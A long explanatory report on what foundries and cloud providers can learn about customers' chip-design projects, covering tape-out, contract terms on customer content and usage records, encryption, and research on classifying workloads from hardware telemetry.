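Certification covers the security of a cloud or the accuracy of a tool, not the approval of a customer, so a start-up that rents a certified environment still has to apply for the foundry's design kit.

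Samsung launched its own platform, the SAFE Cloud Design Platform, in June 2020 with Rescale, a company that specializes in running engineering software in the cloud (Samsung, 2020). Customers can use their own Synopsys licenses alongside Samsung's process files (Synopsys, 2020). Intel's arrangement is closer to TSMC's. It formed an alliance for secure cloud design, with AWS and Microsoft as the first cloud members (Intel, 2022).

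### Tape-out

Tape-out follows weeks of exchanges with the foundry. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) gives the dates for a shared 7-nanometer run, in which several customers put small designs on the same wafers to split the cost. Customers had to return a signed quote or purchase order by February 6, a trial layout by March 11 and the final layout by April 5. Tape-out followed on April 7, with finished chips expected in August. A start-up might test one block of a large accelerator on such a run, though the full chip would need its own masks. Muse offers universities a 2-square-millimeter block at 7 nanometers for $62,000.

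*Tapeout*, a guide to submitting a chip called ERASICv1 to TSMC through Muse, describes what the designers must prepare. For the trial submission, they send the layout, a checksum (a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if the file does) and a summary of every design rule check, run with the latest rule files. Before the final submission, they fill empty areas of the chip with extra shapes to help the factory make each layer even. They must also document every remaining rule violation in a waiver request. A spreadsheet sent with the layout has separate sheets for the chip's specification, contacts, export and shipping.

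Full-chip layout files in the GDSII format can reach hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes, according to Joseph's *OASIS vs GDS*. Sending one terabyte at a gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Designers can shrink the file by converting it to the newer OASIS format, which every major foundry accepts, according to Siemens' *Stop waiting for GDSII layouts to finish loading*.

TSMC's customers can submit tape-outs through TSMC-Online, which TSMC describes as a secure system. MEMS and Nanotechnology Exchange's *Submitting Mask Designs* advises customers with confidential layouts to sign the files and encrypt them with the recipient's public key before uploading them. Only the recipient can then read the files, regardless of whose network they cross.

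The foundry does more work on the customer's file before mask making begins. X-FAB's *How to make the most of your Tape-out* explains that the European foundry first runs its own check on the data and then adds test structures in the narrow strips between chips. A foundry may also have to replace placeholders in the file with circuit blocks whose full layouts the customer never received. This step is called IP merge, and Europractice asks for the final file two weeks earlier when a design needs it. TSMC's *Information Security* lists IP merge, and the mask data preparation and mask making that follow it, among the activities covered by the company's outside security certification.

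### What the foundry receives and what the provider carries

At tape-out, the foundry receives a layout it can read, because it has to turn every layer into a mask. It also receives the check results, waiver requests and customer's forms, and by then it has an order from a named buyer.

The cloud provider carries the same file as encrypted data. It can record the file's size, destination and time of transfer, which could be a clue to what the customer is doing. Before the transfer, the provider also held the layout in storage that the design company rented, but holding the file did not give it permission to open it. If the design needed an IP merge, the stored layout was incomplete unless the foundry did the merging on rented machines. AWS (2023) proposes this arrangement in a presentation whose examples include a chamber for foundry IP merge.

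Customers sometimes tell the provider their schedule, so it doesn't have to infer it. AWS sells a top tier of support in which a named team follows a chip project for about a year. It asks customers to share their design milestones and expected peaks in usage so the team can prepare for the busy weeks before tape-out. The team can also watch for unusual access to stored layout files. AWS may therefore know which month a customer will tape out, though it does not receive the layout as a foundry would.

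### A design house with an undisclosed client

Suppose a company wants to develop an accelerator without attracting attention. It hires a contract design house, which opens a chamber in its own name, loads TSMC's design kit and does the physical design. The client's engineers never log in. They send RTL and receive progress reports through the file quarantine.

The chamber works as intended, admitting only authorized people, keeping the kit inside, and producing complete logs. But the directory lists the design house's engineers, the cloud account and software licenses are in the design house's name, and the client does not appear in any of the records.

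Design houses use foundry cloud platforms. According to *SAFE to design chips via the cloud* (2020), Gaonchips, one of Samsung's design partners, tested Samsung's platform on a 14-nanometer automotive project and cut the running time by 30 percent. Such work is not suspicious, and many clients have ordinary commercial reasons to keep a product secret.

The foundry's approval of the kit helps only partly. SemiWiki's *TSMC Open Innovation Platform* describes the members of TSMC's Design Center Alliance as vetted, but vetting a design house does not vet its clients. TSMC does learn who is receiving its kit through the three-way agreements that imec and Muse use. If the design house signs, however, the agreement identifies the design house rather than its client.

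But if the client's own engineers need to work in the chamber, they would see the kit, and under terms like those for universities, each of them would have to sign for it. A client that wants to stay hidden can avoid this by leaving all the physical design to the design house.

At tape-out, the foundry has another chance to ask who the chip is for, and export rules give it reasons to do so. It can refuse to make masks until the design house names the chip's owner and the destination of the finished chips. The design house could still lie, but the foundry has the layout and can compare the answer with it. The cloud provider could ask the same question in its contract, but could check the answer only against its usage records.

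## Design content and usage records

A cloud provider can store every file of a chip design without knowing what the chip does. Most of what it does know comes from information it creates while renting out machines.

Design content is the RTL, netlists, layouts and design-kit files, and everything the tools produce from them. Usage records are what the provider logs about a customer and its machines without opening the customer's files. When a routing tool writes a layout file, the shapes in the file are design content, while the file's size, the time it was written and the type of machine that wrote it are usage records.

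The logs of a design chamber are usually design content rather than usage records. They may name each engineer and file, but the customer usually owns them and keeps them in its own account like any other file. Usage records can be as sensitive as content. A start-up might worry more about a competitor learning its tape-out date than about someone reading the RTL of a routine memory controller.

AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* make nearly the same distinction. Content includes the software, data, text and images that a customer transfers to AWS, and any results the customer computes from them. A netlist that a synthesis tool produces on a rented machine is therefore content, just like the RTL it came from. Account information covers the names, email addresses and billing details that a customer supplies when opening or managing an account. AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) does not apply to content.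 AWS's service terms (2026) also use the term "individualized usage data" for data about the use of its services that AWS identifies with a particular account.

Google Cloud's privacy notice of April 2026 distinguishes customer data from service data, which it defines as personal information. The address from which an engineer logs in is clearly service data. The power draw of a server rack is also a usage record, but it probably falls outside the definition because it isn't about a person. A privacy notice is therefore an incomplete list of what a provider records.

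### Three meanings of "can see"

People who say that a provider "can see" something may mean that the provider is technically able to see it, is allowed to by contract and law, or routinely records it. All three are true of the number of hours a customer rents a machine, but for other information, often only one or two are true.

Suppose the start-up stores its RTL code on AWS and lets AWS manage the encryption keys. AWS's systems decrypt the code whenever the start-up opens it, so AWS has everything it would need to read it. But AWS (2026) promises in its customer agreement not to access or use content except as necessary to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Storing the code also doesn't create any record of what it describes.

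A provider can also be permitted to access a customer's design but unable to read it. If a start-up encrypts its RTL in its own office and keeps the key there, a court could order AWS to hand over the file, but AWS could supply only an unreadable copy.

Existing tools can count how many calculations an AI accelerator performs at each level of numerical precision. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud providers could help regulate AI, says that providers do not usually collect this data about individual customers, and that a provider would need clear policies on collecting it in its terms of service.

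The records available also depend on when someone asks for them. Google Cloud keeps most types of service data for up to 180 days, but keeps some longer for purposes such as investigating fraud or meeting a legal demand. It typically keeps payment records for at least five years. If a chip takes 18 months to develop, Google may have deleted the detailed records of the first simulations long before tape-out, but it would typically still have the payment records.

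AWS may use information about how customers use its services to improve those services, but it promises not to use individualized usage data to compete with a customer. A record of a customer's machine hours could therefore be available to the team that plans new data centers but not to the team that designs AWS's own chips.

Under European privacy law, the place from which an engineer logs in can be personal data, and Heim and colleagues warn that a provider needs a solid legal basis to process such data for a new purpose. The number of gates in a chip is not personal data, though it may be worth far more to a competitor. The contract and trade-secret law protect it instead.

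### Five classes of data

Heim and colleagues studied whether cloud providers could help governments oversee the training of the largest AI models. They reviewed the privacy policies of AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and three smaller providers, and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data that could be useful for oversight into five classes. These classes also fit chip design well, though the study does not discuss it. The table below adds chip examples to their scheme, and its last two columns give their findings.

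| Class | Examples from a chip project | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Company name, payment details, engineers' login times and locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Machine types and hours, growth in storage, EDA software bought through the provider | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster-level data | Power use, traffic between compute machines, file systems and the license server | Yes | Probably, at some cost in speed |
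| Node-level data | How hard the processor and memory of one machine are working | Some do | Probably, at some cost in speed |
| Workload-level code and data | RTL, netlists, layouts, design-kit files, tool scripts and results | No | Unclear |

Customer information is the easiest clue to falsify, though it seems the most direct. Google Cloud collects names, contact details and job titles when a customer opens an account, and a title such as "physical design lead" can suggest that the customer designs chips. Login addresses may show that one group of engineers works in Bangalore and another in Austin. A company that wants to hide can use a vague job title and route its connections through another country. If a design house holds the account, even accurate information will identify the design house rather than the company it is designing the chip for.

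Billing data is much harder to fake, because the customer can't use a machine without ordering it. The start-up's bills might show a thousand small machines in use for most of a year, followed by a few dozen with a terabyte of memory or more. They would also show how fast its storage grew. This pattern may or may not be enough to identify chip design reliably.

Purchases through the provider's marketplace, its online shop for other companies' software, can be more explicit. If a customer orders a simulator there, the provider's records include the product's name. Large design companies usually bring licenses they already have, so their bills may list only machines and storage.

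Cluster-level data describes how a group of machines works together. A thousand simulations that start at once create a burst of network traffic, because they all contact the license server and read the same libraries from shared storage. Heim and colleagues list the amount of traffic between machines among the data that providers already collect to keep their services running, but they do not list a lasting record of every connection. A provider probably knows that the start-up's network was busy at two in the morning, but may not have kept a record that 1,000 machines contacted one server then. If the license server is in the start-up's own building, the provider carries the requests to an outside address, probably over an encrypted link.

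Node-level data comes from a single machine, and the evidence that providers already collect it is less clear. Heim and colleagues describe this class of data as "potentially" already collected, but a more detailed list in their work marks some of the same measurements, such as how busy an accelerator's cores are, as collected without that qualifier. For chip design, the most interesting measurement would be memory use, since placement and routing need so much memory. The provider always knows how much memory it rented out, because that is in the bill. How much a program is using is harder to tell from outside, because the customer's operating system manages the memory.

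A customer can hide more by renting a whole physical machine, an arrangement called bare metal. Most rented machines are virtual, so the provider runs a control program beneath the customer's operating system and can take measurements there. On bare metal, the customer supplies all the software. The provider still controls the network, but Heim and colleagues say node-level data is difficult to collect in this arrangement.

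Cloud providers typically can't retain or inspect workload-level code and data, which for chips means the design content. Heim and colleagues stress that this limit is deliberate. They also warn that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data, so the boundary between metadata and content is not perfectly sharp.

### Checking the classes against current terms

The providers' terms in 2026 support most of this classification. Google Cloud states that it records account details, payments, settings, the names and attributes of rented resources, usage, performance metrics and IP addresses. These records cover the first two classes and probably much of the cluster-level class. Google's phrase "quality and performance metrics" is too general to show which node-level measurements it keeps.

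AWS's documents confirm that it holds account information and usage data tied to accounts, but they don't list each measurement. For Microsoft, the main evidence comes from Heim and colleagues (2024), who reviewed its privacy policy and cited published research in which Microsoft, Google and Alibaba each analyzed technical records from their own clusters. That research shows that Microsoft has collected such records and found them useful, but not that it keeps them for every customer.

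Google Cloud also says it uses "algorithms to recognize patterns in Service Data" and combines service data with information from other Google products. The passage was still in Google's notice on September 29, 2026, according to *Service Data combined with other Google product data*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The listed purposes include billing, security, support, advice on cutting costs and compliance with legal obligations, but not looking for accelerator developers. If a law required Google to look for them, it could cite the legal compliance purpose. Customers with a special addendum on service data have a different list of purposes.

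AWS can also learn about a customer's work by asking. Its service terms let it request information or materials related to a customer's content to verify that the customer is following the agreement. The agreement requires compliance with export-control law, and the customer must also confirm that neither it nor any party that owns or controls it is on the Entity List, the US government's list of organizations to which exports need a license. AWS could therefore reasonably ask a customer what it is designing if it suspected a violation. This right to request information is broader than its right to inspect the content itself, though the customer could lie. AWS may also suspend a customer whose use of its services could expose AWS to liability.

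A government can sometimes see more of a customer's content than the provider does. In its FAQs, AWS promises to try to redirect any government demand for content to the customer. If the law still compels AWS to disclose the content, AWS says it will notify the customer unless the law forbids it.

### What encryption removes from view

Customers can hide some design content from a provider in several ways, but none of these hides all of the usage records.

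| Protection | What it removes from the provider's view | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest, with keys the provider manages | Content on a disk, for anyone without access to the keys | The provider's technical ability to decrypt; all usage records |
| Keys the customer holds outside the cloud | Stored content | Content in memory while a tool is running; all usage records |
| Limits on operator access | Content, for the provider's staff | Access under listed exceptions; all usage records |
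| Confidential computing | Content in memory while a tool is running | Machine types, hours, power, traffic and storage size |

Encryption at rest makes files on a disk unreadable without a key, which protects a start-up if someone steals the drive. When AWS manages the keys, its systems can still decrypt the files, and they must do so whenever an engineer at the start-up opens one.

Customers can keep control of the keys instead. In the strictest version, the start-up encrypts files before uploading them and never gives the provider the key. This works well for an archive of old layouts but is not enough for daily design work, because a routing tool has to read the netlist. The start-up therefore has to decrypt the netlist on the rented machine, and the readable copy stays in that machine's memory while the job runs, which may take days.

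AWS says that it prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customer data, even for maintenance, and that it designs its systems to prevent such access. It makes exceptions when the customer asks for help, when access is necessary to prevent fraud and abuse, and when the law requires it. This policy is stricter than the customer agreement, which lets AWS access content to maintain its services. Customers who rely on the stricter policy are partly trusting AWS's description of its own engineering.

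Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed, which encrypted storage does not. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so the machine's operator can't read it. The start-up could run its routing job without exposing a readable netlist to the provider, if the tool works on the protected machines available. Protections of this kind reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because researchers have found ways for information to leak through them.

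Even if confidential computing worked perfectly, the provider would still have to supply 40 large-memory machines for three weeks, power them, carry their traffic and bill the start-up. Confidential computing would hide the netlist, but three of the five classes would be almost unchanged. Whether node-level data would shrink depends on which measurements the protected machine still allows.

Heim and colleagues suggest that the same protected hardware could also let a customer prove certain facts about a computation to a provider or regulator without revealing the rest. In chip design, a customer might run an agreed checking program on its netlist inside the protected area and release only the result, such as whether the design is within an agreed limit. Heim and colleagues think the method still needs technical development for AI computations. Using it for chip design would also require a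 program that reliably measures the relevant property and a way to show that the customer had submitted its real design.

### Cases near the line

File names and tags contain little data but can reveal a lot. A tag is a label that a customer attaches to a rented resource, often to sort its bills. If an engineer tags 200 machines with "inference-accelerator-tapeout", the provider can read their purpose from the tag instead of inferring it from memory sizes. AWS does not treat tags, resource names or access permissions as content, and it advises customers not to put confidential information in them. Google Cloud likewise counts resource identifiers as service data.

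The name of a file inside a virtual disk is content because it is part of the data on the disk. In cloud storage that keeps each file as a separate object, the name is harder to classify. The customer chose it to describe its own data, but the provider's system needs it to find the object. Careful customers can choose names and tags that reveal little, such as "project-blue", so tags are most informative about customers with no reason to hide their work.

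Support tickets can move design information from customer content into service data without anyone noticing. For example, an engineer whose placement job keeps crashing on a rented machine might paste 50 lines of the tool's output into a ticket, including the name of the block that failed, "matrix_multiply_array_3", and its gate count. Those lines were customer content on the start-up's disk, but Google Cloud classifies support communications as service data. It keeps records of them and may share a ticket with outside companies that provide support. The provider is fully entitled to read the design details in the ticket because the customer sent them.

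Some cloud providers rent out field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture, by the hour. Chip designers use FPGAs to try out a design before paying for masks. In a typical service, the customer compiles its design for the FPGA and submits the result to the provider, whose software checks it and builds the final file that configures the chip. Building this file itself lets the provider reject a design that might damage the hardware or interfere with the parts of the FPGA reserved for its own use.

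The submitted file is clearly design content, since it describes every logic element and connection. The provider's software has to process it, and a contract that allows access to content as necessary to provide the service presumably permits this. The provider's employees have no obvious need to look at the file, and the build doesn't automatically record that the design is, for example, an accelerator. The provider could probably write software to check for large arrays of multipliers, but surveillance would be a different purpose from providing the service. Many FPGA customers also never intend to make a chip. They rent FPGAs because their calculations run faster on them, and a design full of multipliers may be a program for processing video.

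With hosted EDA, the cloud provider's customer and billing records describe the EDA vendor, so the provider may know less about the design company than under any other arrangement. If the vendor serves 30 design companies from one account, the provider may have difficulty telling even which company used which machine hours. The vendor knows which company each engineer works for and which tools they run.

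AWS's agreement reflects this division. It calls people who use a customer's service "end users" and makes the customer responsible for them. The customer's confirmation about the Entity List covers the customer and whoever owns or controls it, but does not mention end users. The EDA vendor must still obey export-control law when it serves end users. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made AI models from their definition of a compute provider. Their definition would presumably exclude hosted EDA for the same reason, and a rule based on it would then not cover the EDA vendor, which has better information than the cloud provider.

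AI assistants receive design content more directly than any of these services. When an engineer asks a hosted model to find a bug in 300 lines of RTL, the code goes into the prompt, and the model has to process it in readable form. AWS's definition of content includes text that a customer transfers for processing, so a prompt has the same contractual status as a stored file. The two are technically very different, because the provider runs software designed to interpret the prompt.

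The terms allow some automatic inspection of prompts. AWS lists its coding tool Kiro and its assistant Amazon Q among the services that run on Amazon Bedrock, its platform for AI models, and says Bedrock's automated abuse detection may apply to them. It also says these services may process content in a different region from the one the customer normally uses. A start-up that keeps its RTL in a closed chamber in one country might therefore send parts of it to another when an engineer asks one of these tools a question. Nothing in AWS's terms suggests that its abuse detection looks for accelerator designs. But a current model could probably recognize a matrix-multiplication unit in RTL, so the main barrier to such a search would be permission.

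The AI assistant and the cloud service often come from different companies. If an engineer runs simulations on AWS and asks another company's model about the results, AWS has a record of the machine hours and the other company has the code. When Cadence's ChipStack agent runs on Google Cloud with Google's Gemini model, Google may hold the usage records and also process parts of the design, though different rules still apply to the two kinds of data.

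### When the provider is a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own AI accelerators. A start-up that rents machines from one of them to develop a better accelerator stores its design on a competitor's disks and gives that competitor records of its usage.

Usage records would mainly expose the start-up's schedule and the size of its effort. A long rise in simulation followed by a burst of large-memory jobs could suggest that tape-out was near. A second burst a few months later might mean that the first chip had a serious fault. The number of people who log in roughly indicates the size of the team. A rival would find all of this useful, especially when deciding when to announce its own product. The records would not contain the chip's architecture, and estimating the chip's speed from them would be very hard.

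AWS addresses the conflict in its service terms, where it promises not to use individualized usage data to compete with a customer's "products and services". The promise also applies to content, so it covers the start-up's RTL as well as its machine hours. AWS doesn't treat tags as content, but the promise probably covers them too because AWS can link them to an account.

The customer agreement also reserves each side's right to develop products that compete with the other's. The two provisions are compatible because Amazon may sell a rival accelerator but may not use the start-up's data to do so. If they did conflict, the service terms would take priority under the agreement.

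The promise covers usage data that AWS identifies with an account, so it does not clearly prevent AWS from studying combined figures for all its chip-design customers. Those figures could still reveal a good deal if only three customers were developing accelerators. The promise also does not specify whether "products and services" include a chip the customer has not yet announced, although that is the natural reading for a company whose only product is in development.

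Enforcement is a bigger problem. The start-up has no easy way to find out who inside Amazon has looked at its records. Even if it proved a breach, the standard agreement excludes compensation for lost profits and opportunities, and limits most liability to what the customer paid for the services involved over the previous 12 months. A start-up that had spent $3 million on those services in that period could recover at most about $3 million, even if it lost its market because of the leak. For customers with accounts in the European Union, these limits do not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. In the United States, disputes normally go to arbitration, but a customer can still ask a court to stop the misuse of its intellectual property. Large customers may have separate agreements with different terms.

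Google Cloud's privacy notice instead lists the permitted purposes for using service data, and competing with a customer is not one of them. Google also limits access to employees and contractors who need the data for their work. But the list includes "internal reporting and analysis of applicable product and business operations", which is broad enough that a start-up might still worry about how Google will use the data. A start-up that wanted an explicit promise like AWS's would need to get one in its contract.

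There seems to be no widely known case of a cloud provider using a chip customer's content or usage records to develop a competing chip. This is only mildly reassuring, since the customer might never find out. Providers do have a strong reason not to misuse this data, because one proven case could drive away customers in every industry where Amazon, Google or Microsoft also competes. AMD used Microsoft's cloud for part of its design work, which suggests that large chip companies can find the risk acceptable, at least for selected jobs.

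There is no such conflict when Amazon's engineers design an accelerator on AWS or Google's design one on Google Cloud, but there is also no independent observer. Heim and colleagues raise this problem for AI companies that train models in their own data centers. The developer and the provider are essentially the same organization, so it has little reason to report itself. They suggest whistleblower protections or direct inspections by a regulator. A Chinese cloud company that designed accelerators on its own machines would also lack an independent observer. It would hold the complete usage records, with no copy at any foreign provider.

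## Recognizing chip design from usage records

A provider can identify chip designers from its usage records only if their work leaves a pattern that other customers' work does not. Programs use machines differently. A routing tool can keep several processor cores and a large memory busy for hours, while a web server spends much of its time waiting for requests. But cloud customers run many kinds of programs, and some of those programs probably use machines much as EDA tools do.

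### What a workload signature is

A workload is whatever a machine or group of machines is computing. Its signature is a pattern of measurements that distinguishes it from other workloads. Hossain, Mebratu and colleagues (2022), in *CWD*, a study by researchers at Intel, describe the measurements with a formula:

t = f(w, i, Σ)

Here t is the record of measurements, w is the program, i is its input, and Σ is everything else that affects the run, such as the processor and operating system version. Workload classification means inferring w from t. This is hard because one program can produce different measurements with different inputs or on different machines, and two programs can produce similar measurements.

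Every second, their method reads hardware counters, which count events inside the processor, such as failures to find data in its fast cache memory. It divides the run into phases where the readings change abruptly, summarizes each phase with statistics such as the mean and variance, and compares the result with summaries of known programs. It also accepts a match with part of a longer run, since an observer may see only part of the work. To keep the problem manageable, Hossain and colleagues assume that the unknown program runs on the same hardware as the known ones. A cloud provider would therefore have to collect summaries for each of the many machine types it rents out, or find measurements that vary little between them.

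Even a classifier that identifies every program correctly can also mistake the user's purpose. When TSMC and Siemens certified tools on AWS, the machines did much the same work as in a real project, but no customer was designing a product. Such a classifier would have mistaken this work for product design, and it would make the same mistake with university courses and the routine tests that EDA vendors run on their own software.

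Nobody appears to have published a classifier tested on EDA jobs using only what a provider can measure. The case for a chip design signature therefore rests on analogy with other programs and on measurements of EDA tools taken from inside the systems running them.

Providers may have built such a classifier privately, since Heim and colleagues found that they often use technical data to understand customers' workloads. But a classifier needs examples with known labels, and a provider can't easily get these for outside customers. *Towards Cloud Efficiency with Large-scale Workload Characterization* (2024) describes a survey in which annotators sorted workloads into six classes by reading their owners' descriptions and information from an internal directory. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, and most disputes concerned workloads that fitted more than one class. A provider doesn't have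 descriptions like these for an outside customer's workloads unless it asks for them.

### How four EDA jobs differ

Hosny and Reda made the most detailed public measurements of EDA tools on cloud-like machines. They took a small processor core through synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis, using a commercial set of tools on a server with 14 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. To imitate a cloud server with several tenants, they used a Linux feature that divides up a machine's resources.

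Each job used the processor differently. Placement had the highest cache miss rate, which fell from 45 percent on one virtual processor to 34 percent on eight, where it had more cache to use. Routing's miss rate was 27 percent on one and 30 percent on eight. Synthesis and timing analysis had far fewer misses.

Processors save time by predicting which way a program will go at each fork, and routing also had a higher rate of wrong predictions than the other jobs. Hosny and Reda attribute this to the way a router tries a path for a wire, rips the wire out when it finds a conflict, and tries again.

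Placement also used vector instructions more than any other job, because it calculates how small shifts of many gates would change the total wire length. Timing analysis came second, because it adds up delays along thousands of paths.

The table shows how long their model predicts each job would take on the same core.

| Job | 1 virtual processor | 2 | 4 | 8 | Speedup from 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
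| Synthesis | 6,100 s | 4,342 s | 3,449 s | 3,352 s | 1.8 times |
| Placement | 1,206 s | 905 s | 644 s | 519 s | 2.3 times |
| Routing | 10,461 s | 5,514 s | 2,894 s | 1,692 s | 6.2 times |
| Timing analysis | 183 s | 119 s | 90 s | 82 s | 2.2 times |

These profiles look like a good basis for a signature, but a cloud provider would have difficulty using them. Hosny and Reda read the counters with a Linux tool on the machine that was running the jobs. A provider might be able to read some of the same counters from beneath a customer's virtual machine, but Hosny and Reda did not test whether the differences would still be clear from there. With billing data alone, the provider would know only that a customer had rented a machine for between 82 seconds and three hours.

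The speedups are even harder for the provider to observe. To measure one, it would have to see the same job run on machines of several sizes, and customers have little reason to repeat a job that way. The speedup also depends on the design. For the smaller circuits Hosny and Reda tried, routing was almost as fast on four virtual processors as on eight.

Hosny and Reda's prediction model can't identify a design either, because it predicts a set of running times from a known design, represented as a graph of gates and connections. They trained and tested it on 330 different netlists made from 18 benchmark designs, and held the tools, the process, the settings and the type of machine constant. Its average error was 13 percent for the jobs that start from a netlist and 5 percent for synthesis. A provider knows the type of machine but usually none of the rest. Many different designs could take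 1,692 seconds to route, and a weather simulation could run for the same length of time.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns that last possibility. Hosny and Reda were trying to help design teams choose machines, so they compared EDA jobs only with one another. They also left out simulation, which takes up much of a chip project's computing.

### What Intel's logs look like

Records from Intel, which has run its design software on its own servers for decades, fill part of this gap. EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* describes the company's compute farm in 2013, when it had 39,000 servers and 610,000 cores for EDA. Shesha Krishnapura, who ran these systems, said that logic design, which includes simulation, took 70 percent of the computing in a chip project and physical design took the other 30 percent. About 90 percent of the work was limited by processor speed rather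 than by the network or storage, and most programs used only one core. Simulators gained little from using more, running at most 2.3 times faster even with eight parallel threads.

Intel used its own scheduler, NetBatch, to assign this work to machines, and later released some of the accounting logs to researchers. According to the Parallel Workloads Archive's *Intel Netbatch*, the logs cover 48,821,850 jobs from November 2012, an average of about 19 a second. The jobs ran in four large pools of servers, three on the American west coast and one in Israel. The logs have one line for each completed job, and anyone can download them.

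In *Heuristics for Resource Matching in Intel's Compute Farm*, Shai, Shmueli and Feitelson analyzed a month of such records from four pools. Nearly all jobs asked for a single core, and most asked for 8 gigabytes of memory or less. A minority needed 16 or 32 gigabytes, or more. These figures, obtained without opening any design files, fit simulation very well, because simulation involves a vast number of small, separate tests and a few large jobs.

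Shai and colleagues divided one company's jobs from a single month into groups of 1,000 and found that the pools differed. In one pool, many groups had an average memory request above 20 gigabytes, and one group averaged more than two cores per job. Another pool had almost no bursts of multi-core jobs, but its demand for memory alternated between high and unusually low. A provider that learned to recognize chip design from one of these pools might not recognize it in another.

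The timing of the work also seems distinctive, at least at first sight. *On the Feasibility of Dynamic Rescheduling on the Intel Distributed Computing Platform*, by Zhang, Phan and colleagues, examines about a year of records from 20 pools. On average, only around 40 percent of the cores were busy, and the figure usually stayed between 20 and 60 percent. Occasionally, many urgent jobs arrived at once, and the effects lasted from several hours to a week. A cloud customer would probably delete idle machines, so the same bursts would appear in the provider's bills as hundreds of machines started together and soon deleted.

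Chip design usage also follows a daily pattern. Krishnapura told EnterpriseTech that engineers often sent their designs to the largest clusters overnight so they could look at the failures the next morning. But a provider would see a similar pattern in any business that runs its reports at night.

Intel's logs are much more detailed than a cloud provider's records would be, because they come from the scheduler, which in most cloud arrangements belongs to the customer. If a start-up runs 500 simulations one after another on a rented machine, its scheduler lists 500 jobs, but the provider may record only one machine and its running time. The memory figures in Intel's logs are the amounts engineers requested when they submitted the jobs, and a provider doesn't receive those requests.

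Intel's work also isn't typical of a fabless company. Intel has its own factories, so its farm prepares masks, altering the shapes on each layer of a chip so that they print correctly. This took up to 30,000 cores for the most complex layers. A start-up leaves that work to its foundry. The figures are also more than a decade old, and some tools now spread a single job over thousands of cores, as in AMD's verification runs on Microsoft's cloud.

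Intel did not use virtual machines for this work. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which virtualization made chip simulations 10 to 20 percent slower. The slowdown may well be smaller today, but a customer who cared about it would have reason to rent whole physical machines, where the provider can measure the least.

The logs show what one chip company's computing looks like, but not whether other users' computing looks the same. A bank valuing its investments under thousands of economic scenarios or a laboratory comparing genomes can also run millions of short jobs on single cores. Testing whether a provider could tell the three apart would require the same kind of records from each.

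### Experiments with other programs

Researchers have made such comparisons for scientific programs and AI. The oldest relevant experiment is probably also the closest to chip design, because it used ordinary processors and measurements that a data center operator can take without the user's help. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, recorded the electricity use of a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A single sensor on the rack's power supply took 120 readings a second, and a program used them to try to identify which of a few scientific benchmarks was running. The work was done between 2015 and 2017, so it is mainly of historical interest.

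Recall is the share of a program's runs that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its identifications of that program that are right. Both varied widely between programs, which an average would hide. For three of the programs, both were 100 percent. For another, recall was only 3 percent, because its power use was easy to confuse with that of two others. The classifier found every run of a program that sorts numbers, but its precision for that program was 17 percent, meaning that about five in six of the runs it identified as sorting were other programs.

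A real rack runs several jobs at once, which Copos and Peisert simulated by adding recordings together. Average accuracy fell as they added more jobs, though they could still identify one resource-hungry program with precision and recall of about 93 percent when ten others were running. Their classifier could recognize only programs they had trained it on. They accepted this because a few applications account for most of the computing at many scientific computing centers, but a public cloud runs a much wider mix of programs.

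Classification is easier when the classifier can examine the program itself. In *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) compared short codes calculated from program files, with similar files producing similar codes. They tested this method on 5,333 files from 92 scientific applications. A combined measure of precision and recall averaged 90 percent across the classes. The test included applications that the classifier had never seen and was supposed to label as unknown.

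Scanning program files would probably work well for EDA, because many design companies use the same commercial tools from three large vendors. But the files are the customer's content, so the provider would need permission to scan them. Jakobsche and Ciorba chose this method partly because the alternatives are unreliable. Users can give a job any name, and an unfamiliar input can change how a program uses the machine enough that a classifier mistakes it for another program.

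The most accurate results come from GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to determine whether a GPU was training an AI model or doing something else, such as answering questions with a finished model, rendering images or mining cryptocurrency. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chip already provides and that don't expose the code or data, including temperature, power draw, memory use and clock speeds.

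Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time across the whole collection. It found 98.9 percent of the training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others. It also worked on new hardware if it had learned from a variety of machines. When Rahman and Tajdari left each GPU model in turn out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was above 99 percent for every model. But a classifier that had learned from only one consumer GPU was often right less than half the time on data-center GPUs.

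The tests also included training runs that somebody had tried to disguise. For types of disguise that the classifier had not been trained on, accuracy averaged 95.2 percent without the hardest cases and 92.2 percent with them. On the hardest cases alone, accuracy ranged from 43 to 87 percent.

These results assume that whoever does the monitoring can trust the readings. In the cloud version of the scenario, the customer controls the programs but not the machine's underlying software. That isn't true of a customer who rents a bare-metal server and installs all of its software.

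An outside sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples, at 10 million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the model.

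Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the four types of disguise and between 48 and 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. They present these results as an improvement on the earlier study, but they mistakenly give its average for unfamiliar disguises as 98.2 percent, which was its accuracy for the whole collection. The average for unfamiliar disguises was 95.2 or 92.2 percent, so the gap between the two methods may be larger than they suggest. However, all their data came from one GPU.

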